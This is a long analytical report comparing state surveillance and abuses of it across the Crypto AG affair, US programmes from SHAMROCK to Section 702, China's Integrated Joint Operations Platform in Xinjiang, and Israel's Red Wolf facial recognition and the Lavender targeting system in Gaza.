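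The rigging itself had been public for much longer. The Baltimore Sun reported on the NSA's dealings with Crypto in 1995, and *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) treated the documents as new but the sabotage as already known. At least half a dozen countries suspended or cancelled contracts after the publicity of the 1990s, but most customers stayed. The governments that had been spied on said very little in 2020, and Swissinfo suggested that commenting would have meant admitting negligence.

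### Whether the spying was justified

Inman said he had no qualms at all about the operation. Nearly every state with the means to spy on foreign governments does so, and some of Crypto's victims were eager to spy too. When Argentina discovered a weakness in its machines, it asked the firm to repair them without telling neighbouring countries, so that Argentina could read their messages. A government that knows what others intend may also be less likely to start a war by mistake.

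This is a reasonable defence of spying on Iran or Libya, but it is less persuasive for Italy or Spain, and it does not excuse sending unwitting salesmen to countries that might imprison them. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation worked directly only against countries that had trusted a Swiss company. Almost none of the people whose governments were spied on could vote in American elections.

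How the United States acted on its knowledge of other governments' crimes is a more serious matter. In the 1970s Argentina, Chile and other South American dictatorships used Crypto machines to coordinate Operation Condor, their joint campaign to hunt down opponents. One Condor unit, a death squad based in Buenos Aires, launched 21 operations in Europe and elsewhere, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Condor* (2025). Miller and Mueller found no sign in the documents of a substantial American effort to expose or stop the abuses. American ambassadors received instructions in 1976 to express serious concern about the assassination plans, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called off the warnings that September.

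A former senior CIA official replied that intelligence agencies cannot right every wrong they read about, and pointed out that in the Second World War the Allies sometimes let attacks go ahead to avoid revealing that they had broken German codes. But Reagan risked exposing the source in 1986 to justify air strikes on Libya. It is unclear which Condor messages the Americans deciphered in time to act on, so nobody can say how many deaths a warning would have prevented.

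American law did little to protect foreign governments from American spies. But the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes embassies' official correspondence inviolable, and the NSA read a great deal of it. Reading a government's messages does not by itself force it to do anything, so apart from the treatment of Bühler, the case for calling the operation an abuse rests mainly on this treaty, which states routinely break.

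Spying on foreign governments can also turn up information about the spies' own citizens. Around the time of the hostage crisis, the NSA learned from intercepted Libyan messages that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was paying President Carter's brother Billy. Inman passed the information to the Justice Department, and Billy Carter eventually had to register as a foreign agent.

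## American surveillance at home, from the telegrams of 1945 to Section 702

American intelligence agencies have used their access to communications against Americans as well as foreigners. From 1945 to the 1970s they secretly copied telegrams, kept lists of citizens to watch and tried to ruin political activists. Congress restricted them in 1978. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 they secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. Another programme, called Section 702 after the law that authorised it, obtains foreigners' messages from American companies. It continues even though the law lapsed in June 2026.

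The government's lead over the people it watched was its access to the companies that carried their messages. Customers could not avoid these companies or know what the companies gave the government.

### Telegrams, watch lists and COINTELPRO

In August 1945, with wartime censorship ending, the army asked RCA, ITT and Western Union to keep supplying copies of international telegrams. The companies worried that this was illegal, and in 1947 the defence secretary assured them that Truman's government would not prosecute. When the NSA was founded in 1952, it took over the arrangement, codenamed SHAMROCK. In the 1960s the companies began supplying telegrams on magnetic tape, so the agency's computers could pick out names and addresses. By the early 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

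The names came from watch lists, which the NSA ran from 1969 under the codename MINARET. The FBI, the CIA and other agencies sent the NSA the names of people whose messages they wanted to see. Between 1967 and 1973 the lists held about 1,650 American names. About 450 were listed for suspected drug trafficking, and the rest for reasons that included terrorism, threats to the president and protest against the Vietnam War. Documents released in 2013 show that the NSA watched Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and two senators. An internal NSA history called the programme "disreputable if not outright illegal".

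The FBI went further and used what it learned to harm people. Under COINTELPRO, its counterintelligence programme against domestic groups, headquarters approved 2,370 actions between 1956 and 1971. The targets included communists, the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired and encouraged violence between rival groups.

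In November 1964 the FBI mailed Martin Luther King Jr. a tape made with microphones hidden in his hotel rooms. An unsigned letter with the tape told him there was only one thing left for him to do and gave him 34 days to do it. King and his advisers understood this as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. The attorney general had approved wiretaps on King's telephones, but no judge had approved the wiretaps or the microphones.

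Burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent copies to newspapers, and the FBI closed COINTELPRO the next month. The attorney general stopped MINARET in 1973, after the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, one of the two senators on the NSA's watch list, was already investigating the agencies when SHAMROCK ended in May 1975.

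Most of these figures come from the Church Committee, which published its final reports in 1976. The committee also found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters. According to the committee, every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let the agencies handle political intelligence. Voters changed the party in power several times in those years, but the practice continued because they did not know about it.

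### The law of 1978

Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Act generally required the government to show a special court probable cause that its target was a foreign power or an agent of one. Both houses also set up permanent intelligence committees.

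The court improved on a system in which officials approved their own wiretaps, but it met in secret and normally heard only the government's side. The act mainly covered surveillance inside the United States, so most of what the NSA collected abroad was governed by rules that presidents wrote.

### The phone records

Weeks after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised surveillance that bypassed the court. The New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005. Congress responded by authorising a version of it, temporarily in 2007 and then as Section 702 in 2008. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes this as retroactive legalisation.

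In another part of Bush's programme, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. From 2006 it did so under orders from the surveillance court, based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that everyone's records were relevant because it needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered, and the court accepted this.

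An NSA analyst searching phone records started with a number suspected of links to terrorism, looked up every number it had been in contact with, and could then do the same for each new number, twice more. If each phone had 75 new contacts, the first step would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000.

USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans, but the government did not confirm it. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which it had obtained from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government then acknowledged the programme.

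The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, reported on the phone records programme in January 2014. With access to classified files, it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not allow the programme.

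In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that Congress had never authorised bulk collection. That August a second appeals court, in Washington, reversed an order against the programme because the plaintiffs had not shown that the NSA had collected their own records. In 2020 a third, in California, ruled in the taxi driver's appeal that the programme had broken the law and was possibly unconstitutional, but it upheld his conviction.

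Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 in June 2015. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to obtain those connected with a particular suspect. Even under this narrower system, the NSA collected more than 400 million records in 2018. It shut the system down in early 2019 after receiving records it had no right to hold because of technical problems.

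### How Section 702 works

Section 702 replaced the individual court order with a yearly one. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a description of the kinds of intelligence they want and their rules for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans' information. If the court approves, analysts choose the targets without a judge reviewing each one. Every target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have foreign intelligence. The government then orders American communications companies to hand over messages to and from the target's accounts.

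Suppose the NSA targets a man in Istanbul, and a woman in Chicago writes to him. Her message goes into the database along with his. The NSA may not target her, and it collects her messages to other people only if they are targets too. But the FBI can search its share of the database for her name without a warrant. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the oversight board's staff, explains that the FBI employee running the search must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving anything else.

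The FBI's share covered only about 3 percent of targets in 2025, those relevant to its own national security investigations. The oversight board argued in 2014 that the programme would be a poor tool for repressing dissent, because the government cannot use it to follow everything an American writes. This is a fair point about collection, but the government could still improperly search messages already in the database.

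The evidence for Section 702's value is much stronger than it was for the phone records programme. PCLOB found Section 702 valuable in 2014, and reported that information from it appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. That figure does not show how often the information changed a decision, and the agencies that ran the searches were PCLOB's source for the threats those searches had helped avert. But PCLOB did see classified material, and in 2014 it was willing to call the phone programme useless.

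### The FBI's searches for Americans

In May 2023 the government released a surveillance court opinion from April 2022 that mentioned more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Those searched included crime victims, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd (McBrien, 2023). One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government found the improper searches in its own reviews, so routine oversight rather than a leak exposed them, but the public learned of them more than a year after the court did.

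The judge warned that he might limit how many FBI staff could use the data. The FBI tightened its rules, and in April 2024 Congress wrote many of the changes into law. The law required each search for an American to be approved beforehand and audited afterwards, and it banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The table gives figures from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

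| Year | Foreign targets | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

The FBI had made 119,383 such searches in 2022, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, so the total fell by 94 percent in three years. These figures count each search term only once, so one cannot subtract the 278,000 from them.

The share of improper searches also seems to have fallen. PCLOB puts the FBI's compliance at 98.5 percent for April to November 2024. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general gave almost the same figure and attributed most of the remaining violations to administrative errors such as typos. At that rate, about 110 of the FBI's searches in 2025 would be improper. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section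 702 of FISA* (2026) says the figures make a strong case for renewing the law and repeats PCLOB's worry that agents may now be too afraid to make proper searches.

But these figures leave out some searches. In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned that an FBI filter let staff narrow the results of a broader search to particular people, including Americans. The FBI did not count or audit these uses, record reasons for them or get approval. The Brennan Center, a law institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, concludes that nobody knows how many searches the FBI made in 2024. PCLOB considers the added risk to privacy small, since the filter mostly showed staff messages that their first search had already found.

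That is probably right about what the staff could see, but picking one American out of a large set of results is what the approval rule is meant to control. The FBI turned off the tool in early 2025. In March 2026 the surveillance court again objected to search filters but approved another year of surveillance, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, which summarises a WIRED report. The government's own deadline for publishing the ruling passed in September.

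PCLOB reports that the FBI's searches for politicians, journalists, religious organisations and similar sensitive subjects also rose, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The increase could reflect more threats against such people or more interest in what they do, and the published numbers do not show which.

### Whether the FBI should need a warrant

The government argues that it can read the messages without going back to a judge because it collected them lawfully. Federal appeals courts have upheld the collection, but courts have been less favourable to the government on the searches. Locke Step writes in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter, that an appeals court held in 2019 that a search needs its own constitutional review. A judge in Brooklyn then found the FBI's warrantless searches for one American resident's messages unconstitutional, though she allowed the evidence.

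A warrant requirement would make some legitimate searches harder. The FBI made at least 786 of its searches in 2025 mainly to protect the person it searched for, such as the possible victim of a foreign hacker, and it would rarely have grounds to suspect that person of anything. More than half the searches concerned people already under investigation, for whom a warrant would be easier to justify. A judge's approval also doesn't guarantee that a search is justified. The FBI's applications to the surveillance court to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step responds that an inspector could find those errors because agents had sworn to a written application.

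### The law lapses and the surveillance continues

The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress postponed the date while it argued about a longer renewal. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029 without a warrant requirement, but on 5 June the Senate declined to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The House then rejected a three-week extension. The vote was only partly about privacy. Many Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting director of national intelligence, Locke Step reports, while 19 Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement.

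Section 702 expired on 12 June, its first lapse since 2008. The surveillance continued because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and in March the court had approved another year of collection, until 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March. It had 606 targets under such orders in 2025, so it could hardly obtain one for each of the nearly 350,000 people it targeted under Section 702. The Congressional Research Service notes that an executive order might fill the gap instead, and in June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft one if necessary. Such an order would bring back surveillance on the president's authority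 alone, which is how Bush's programme began.

The administration wants Congress to renew Section 702 before a Democratic majority takes over in January. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than two dozen civil liberties groups opposed adding it, in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, and argued that reform had become more urgent because AI makes it easier to compile and analyse Americans' data. The analysts who read SHAMROCK telegrams could read only a limited number each month, and AI removes much of that limit.

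A new law on Section 702 might also leave much of the problem unsolved, since the government can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Immigration agencies can use such data in their systems, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a company's contract could forbid the government from analyzing such data.

### An oversight board with one member

The oversight board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025, and by April 2026 only the Republican Beth Williams remained. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the staff published their report on Section 702 that month under rules for a board without a quorum. The report may well be accurate, and its compliance figures match the inspector general's,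 but no full board voted on it and there were no other members who could dissent.

Two of the dismissed members sued. In November 2026 their lawyer told an appeals court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Their chances look worse since the Supreme Court's Slaughter decision earlier that year widened the president's power to dismiss officials.

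### How well the checks worked

The record partly supports the view that American checks work. COINTELPRO, SHAMROCK and the bulk phone programme all ended, and none ended because a foreign rival caught up. Legislators published the government's secrets against its wishes, and courts ruled against it. The surveillance court still sometimes refuses requests. In February 2025 it would not approve a new use of Section 702 against drug trafficking until the agencies strengthened their protections for Americans. FBI searches have also fallen, although the exact figure for 2024 is unreliable.

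The checks were slow, however. SHAMROCK ran for almost 30 years and COINTELPRO for 15. The press reported the bulk collection of phone records after less than five years, but the government did not acknowledge it for nearly 12. The decisive disclosures about COINTELPRO and the phone records came from a burglary and a leak respectively, both crimes. The officials who were supposed to supervise the phone programme knew about it and let it continue, and the judges who approved it accepted a reading of the law that an appeals court later rejected.

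The later Section 702 case is more encouraging, because officials found both the improper searches and the hidden filter through routine oversight. That oversight depended on records, audits and independent reviewers, all of which a government can weaken without repealing any law.

Companies were a weak check on surveillance. The telegraph firms cooperated for decades, relying on a promise that nobody would prosecute them. When Yahoo refused an order under the temporary law of 2007, the surveillance court forced it to comply.

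The reforms helped foreigners least. The number of foreign targets rose by 20 percent in 2025, and the proposed warrant requirement would apply only to searches for information about Americans. American law permits the targeting of foreigners, but it may still violate international human rights law. That depends partly on whether states must respect the privacy of people outside their territory, an obligation the United States has long denied.

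Some protection for foreigners came from abroad. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down agreements that let companies send personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. To preserve these transfers, President Joe Biden issued an order in October 2022 that requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. People in approved countries can also have a complaint reviewed, but they do not learn whether the United States had been watching them. A president can revoke the order without asking Congress, and it relies on the oversight board to review the complaints process.

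## China's predictive policing system in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of about 26 million people in north-western China, police have used a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. It gathers records on nearly every resident and sends officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. In 2017 the authorities sent many of those people to camps without trial. Xinjiang had no independent courts or free press to stop this, and its residents could not vote the officials out. The case shows what a government can do with surveillance technology when it faces none of the checks that eventually restrained American agencies.

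About 45 percent of Xinjiang's people are Uyghurs, who are mostly Muslim and speak a Turkic language. After riots in 2009 and several deadly attacks, the Chinese government began a "Strike Hard" campaign in May 2014 against what it called terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Mass detentions began about a year later.

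### From a meter reading to a police visit

The fullest account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app through which officials exchange information with the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to take the app apart and read its source code. Without a password, Human Rights Watch could not log in or connect to the servers, but it rebuilt some of the app's screens from the code, and someone who knew the app recognised them. This method reveals the app's instructions to officials on what to look for and do in late 2017, when that version was published, but much less about how the central computers chose people.

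The platform takes in data from machines all over the region. Some of its cameras recognise faces, and its "wifi sniffers" record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints read ID cards, and gates at some of them secretly collect the identifiers of any phone that passes through. Drivers have to swipe an ID card to buy petrol. The platform also draws on electricity records and apparently parcel deliveries. Officials who visit people's homes add their height, blood type, religion and the colour of the family car. The platform links all of this to each person's national ID number.

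It then looks for things the authorities consider abnormal. Human Rights Watch found a menu in the app of 36 "person types" for special attention. They include people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone, or seldom use their front door. The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype. Sometimes a relative's behaviour, such as getting a new phone number, is enough to raise suspicion.

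Most of the rules seem simple. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform prompts an official to find out why. Human Rights Watch thought the system was less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, though it could not rule out more advanced analysis on the central computers.

If a household uses more electricity than usual, an official receives what the app calls an "investigative mission", with the dates and meter readings, and goes to ask about it. The official picks an explanation from the app's options, such as new appliances, renovation, or tools with no reasonable domestic use, and records whether the police should investigate further. When the platform recognises someone on its list at a checkpoint, it can instruct officers to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

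Former residents described what could happen next. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in a detention centre. A week after his release, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him to keep away from public places and said they updated the list every day. The police also checked another man's phone and found WhatsApp on it. He told them it had come with the phone, and his wife, Inzhu, sent him the receipt they asked for, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards. Officers also searched phones by hand, so the platform may not have flagged him.

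### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, leaked Chinese government documents, show how often a flag led to detention. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published them in November 2019. They include secret bulletins about the platform. Zhu Hailun, a senior security official, forwarded these bulletins to local party secretaries with handwritten orders to act.

Some bulletins each list people who fit one pattern. The regional party command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and applied for Chinese visas. Its *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts at least 4,122 who had used the same ID card to open and close an account three or more times.

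The *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records what officials did. In the week of 19 to 25 June, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live. The English translation garbles some of the prefecture figures, but the totals are clear.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
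| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Officials had taken action on 18,485 people and detained 89 percent of them, sending 22 to the camps for every one they held as a criminal suspect. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials considered almost everyone the system flagged worthy of detention, which is true if one includes the 5,508 people they could not yet detain.

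The bulletin has no figure for people whom officials cleared. Even if they cleared all 419 people without a listed outcome, that would be under 2 percent of the total. Given what the platform counted as suspicious, it is much more likely that officials rarely overruled it than that it was extraordinarily accurate. The app did allow for innocent explanations, so other checks may have ended harmlessly and never reached a bulletin.

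The platform's data also contained mistakes. Officials reported that some of the people flagged had moved away, that some phones were not registered under real names, and that some ID cards belonged to dead people. The party command nevertheless ordered officials to pursue people who were hard to check, calling them "risks within risks". It also told officials to match the punishment to the weight of a person's tags, so several tags could bring harsher treatment.

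Multiplying that week's detentions by 52 would not give a reliable estimate for a year, because the week fell about two months after the mass referrals began and the rate may well have changed.

### What the United Nations found and how China replied

The UN human rights office published its assessment on 31 August 2022, the last day of Michelle Bachelet's term as high commissioner (OHCHR 2022). Its staff studied Chinese laws, court decisions and statistics, along with satellite images and leaked files, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang. Twenty-six of them had been detained or had worked in the region's facilities since 2016.

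The former camp detainees generally described stays of between two and 18 months. None had been free to leave, seen a lawyer, or known at the start how long they would stay. OHCHR concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention took place in the camps from at least 2017 to 2019 and affected a significant proportion of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. It could not confirm a total, but it cited research estimating that the authorities had detained 10 to 20 percent of minority adults in some counties. It said the violations "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity" (quoted in Radio Free Asia, *UN human rights chief issues damning report on Chinese abuses in Xinjiang*, 2022).

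OHCHR's assessment partly relies on the earlier evidence, since it cites both the China Cables and Human Rights Watch. But OHCHR did not rely on any leaked document alone, and it judged a number of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents whom ICIJ consulted, also thought the Cables were genuine, although his employer worked for American intelligence agencies.

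The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). The South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* reports that the government also wrote to Bachelet to urge her not to publish the assessment. The government says that the camps were schools people could leave at any time, that its policies are a lawful response to terrorism, and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist incident since 2016.

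Any government would have had to respond to the violence in Xinjiang before 2016, but that defence does not explain why officials needed to know who avoided using their front door. The defence is also hard to test, because the government controls information about violence in the region, and a period without attacks does not show that detaining so many people was necessary to prevent them.

China's claim that the camps were lawful is weak, because regional rules did not authorise most referrals until October 2018, about 18 months after the detentions began. OHCHR thought China's broad counter-terrorism laws gave the surveillance some legal basis, while Human Rights Watch argued that much of it broke Chinese law, which generally requires a warrant to search a suspect's phone, for example. Whatever Chinese law allows, detaining people for ordinary religious practice or for using WhatsApp violates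 international human rights law, and the detainees had no effective way to contest their detention. This meets every definition of abuse used for the other cases.

The Chinese government says it closed the camps in 2019 and that every trainee graduated. OHCHR could not verify this and noted that the laws behind the camps remained in force. Many people may have gone to prison instead. Courts in Xinjiang sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in 2017, up from 8,136 the year before. These figures cover all crimes, but many of those people must still be in prison.

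In August 2026 the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, a campaign group, claimed that state-imposed forced labour had intensified since the UN's assessment four years earlier (*Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists*). The claim concerns work programmes, not the platform. The most detailed evidence about the platform dates from 2017 to 2019, and it is unclear how much the police still rely on the system.

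### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

Researchers cannot tell from Xinjiang whether surveillance technology reduces unrest by itself, because the government changed so much else there at the same time. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tried to isolate the technology's effect using data from across China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched local governments' contracts for facial recognition with counts of protests and other unrest from a database of news reports. They compared areas over time and found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest.

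It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, since the places that buy most are often those that expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but is outside any government's control. They found that weather that usually favours protest led to less of it in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both the state and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

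The study is good evidence that local governments buy facial recognition in response to unrest, but somewhat weaker evidence that the technology suppresses unrest. The weather is effectively random, but local governments choose how many cameras to buy, and one that buys more may also hire more police or put more pressure on organisers. A database of news reports will also miss protests that no outlet covers. The study doesn't measure how many people the police detained or how many stayed at home out of fear, and it cannot show what the same cameras would do in a country where a judge could order a protester's release.

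### The people behind the software

The platform needed a great many officials. In 2014, Xinjiang began sending 200,000 of them on regular home visits, and the government says that since 2016 about 1.1 million have "paired up" with local families, often staying in their homes. In a leaked speech, China's minister of public security mentioned 7,629 street-corner police stations. Human Rights Watch quotes an official who said that colleagues had worked so hard on the platform's tasks that their eyes were red.

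These officials had strong reasons not to question a flag. The app scored them on the tasks they completed, and during the campaign the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. Supervisors used the app to check that officials were carrying out their orders, whereas American auditors check whether the FBI's searches under Section 702 were proper.

Software can replace some of this labour. Human Rights Watch expected the authorities to automate more of the data collection, which would let fewer officials watch the same number of people. Detaining people would still require police, guards and buildings.

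A better algorithm might have flagged fewer people for using WhatsApp, but the detentions also depended on people having no effective way to appeal. Inzhu had a receipt for her husband's phone, but there was no independent court where she could present it. Although China's counter-terrorism law lets people challenge some decisions, OHCHR had no information on whether this worked in practice. None of the former detainees it interviewed had felt able to contest being sent to the camps.

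## Israel's surveillance and AI targeting of Palestinians

Israel has contested elections and independent courts, and its Palestinian citizens, about a fifth of the population, can vote. More than five million other Palestinians, in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza, cannot vote for its parliament, though Israel controls much of their lives. The Israeli army has scanned their faces at checkpoints and stored recordings of their phone calls. According to some of its intelligence officers, it also used AI to choose whom to bomb in Gaza. This makes Israel a test of whether a democracy's checks protect people outside its electorate.

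Israel's lead over Palestinians depends on infrastructure as much as on software. Israel runs the checkpoints. *‘A million calls an hour’*, a Guardian investigation reposted by AURDIP, explains that Israel has long been able to intercept Palestinian calls because it controls the telephone infrastructure. Palestinians who distrust the network have hardly any alternative.

### Facial recognition in Hebron

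Former soldiers described a smartphone app, Blue Wolf, to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group. A soldier photographs a Palestinian, the app searches an army database for a match, and a colour on the screen indicates whether to let the person go, detain them or arrest them. Units competed to take the most photographs, and the winners got prizes such as a night off. A larger database, Wolf Pack, holds profiles of Palestinians, including where they live, who their relatives are and whether the army wants to question them.

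Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid*, published in May 2023, described another system, Red Wolf, which does not need a soldier with a phone. The army has used it since 2022 at checkpoints in Hebron, a West Bank city where Israeli settlers live among Palestinians. Cameras scan the face of each person who enters, and the software compares it with a database and adds it if it is not already there. One of these checkpoints has at least 24 cameras on the outside. Palestinians who live nearby depend on it to reach shops, schools and clinics, while settlers do not have to use it.

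In Hebron, being missing from the database can be just as bad as being flagged, which was the danger with the platform in Xinjiang. Eyad, a resident, told Amnesty International that soldiers can say a person's name is not in the database and refuse to let him through to his own house.

The army replied that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. Palestinians have attacked soldiers and settlers in Hebron, so the army has reason to check who passes. But some settlers are violent too, and a system meant purely for security would presumably scan them as well, whereas the databases behind Red Wolf contain only Palestinians. In November 2026 the army's chief lawyer, Itai Ofir, admitted that the army had not yet managed to stop attacks by Jewish extremists in the West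 Bank, Ynet's *‘The film distorts reality’* reports.

Red Wolf is an abuse at least in that it coerces people who have no practical way to contest it. Amnesty also considers it a breach of international human rights law. Israel denies that its human rights treaties apply in the occupied territories, a view the International Court of Justice has rejected.

### How Lavender scored people

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, describes how the Israeli army then chose many of its targets in Gaza. It relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war.

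In earlier wars the army bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior, and officers built a case against each one. After the October attack it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, tens of thousands of people, as a target. The army did not know who most of the junior members were.

The officers said that Lavender, an AI system, filled this gap by giving almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned what known militants had in common and looked for the same features in everyone else. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, recommended a similar machine and suggested features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

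The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss the method in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Rehak calls it positive-unlabelled learning. The method starts with known militants and a large group of people whose status is unknown, then looks for people in that group who resemble the militants. An ordinary classifier would instead learn from labelled examples of both militants and civilians. Without confirmed civilians to test the method on, it is hard to measure how often it mistakes a civilian for a militant.

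About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt the system's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target had entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb the home.

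At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If a tenth of them were marked in error, that was 3,700 people. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have approved the whole list in 26 eight-hour days.

The officers said they lowered the required score on days when they ran short of targets, so the true error rate may well have been higher. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people score above 90 and 1,000 of them are civilians. If the army lowers the required score to 80 and adds another 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 are civilians, the error rate rises from 10 to 25 percent, but a sample taken at the higher score would still show about 10 percent.

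The errors also depended on whom the army counted as a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, so the system learned to treat some civilian communication patterns as suspicious. Another common mistake was to bomb a militant's son or brother in his place after the militant had given him his phone.

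### The army's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected most of this account in a published reply to the Guardian, which had early access to the officers' testimony.

| Subject | The officers' account | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | An AI system that scores people as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence; the IDF uses no AI that predicts whether a person is a terrorist |
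| People marked | Up to 37,000 | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Errors | About 10 percent, known in advance | Analysts must verify that each target meets the legal definition; the reply gives no error rate |
| Human review | About 20 seconds for a junior militant | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths | A preset limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Commanders assess each strike separately and reject those with excessive expected harm |
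| Weapons | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Most munitions are guided, and aircraft systems help pilots aim the rest |

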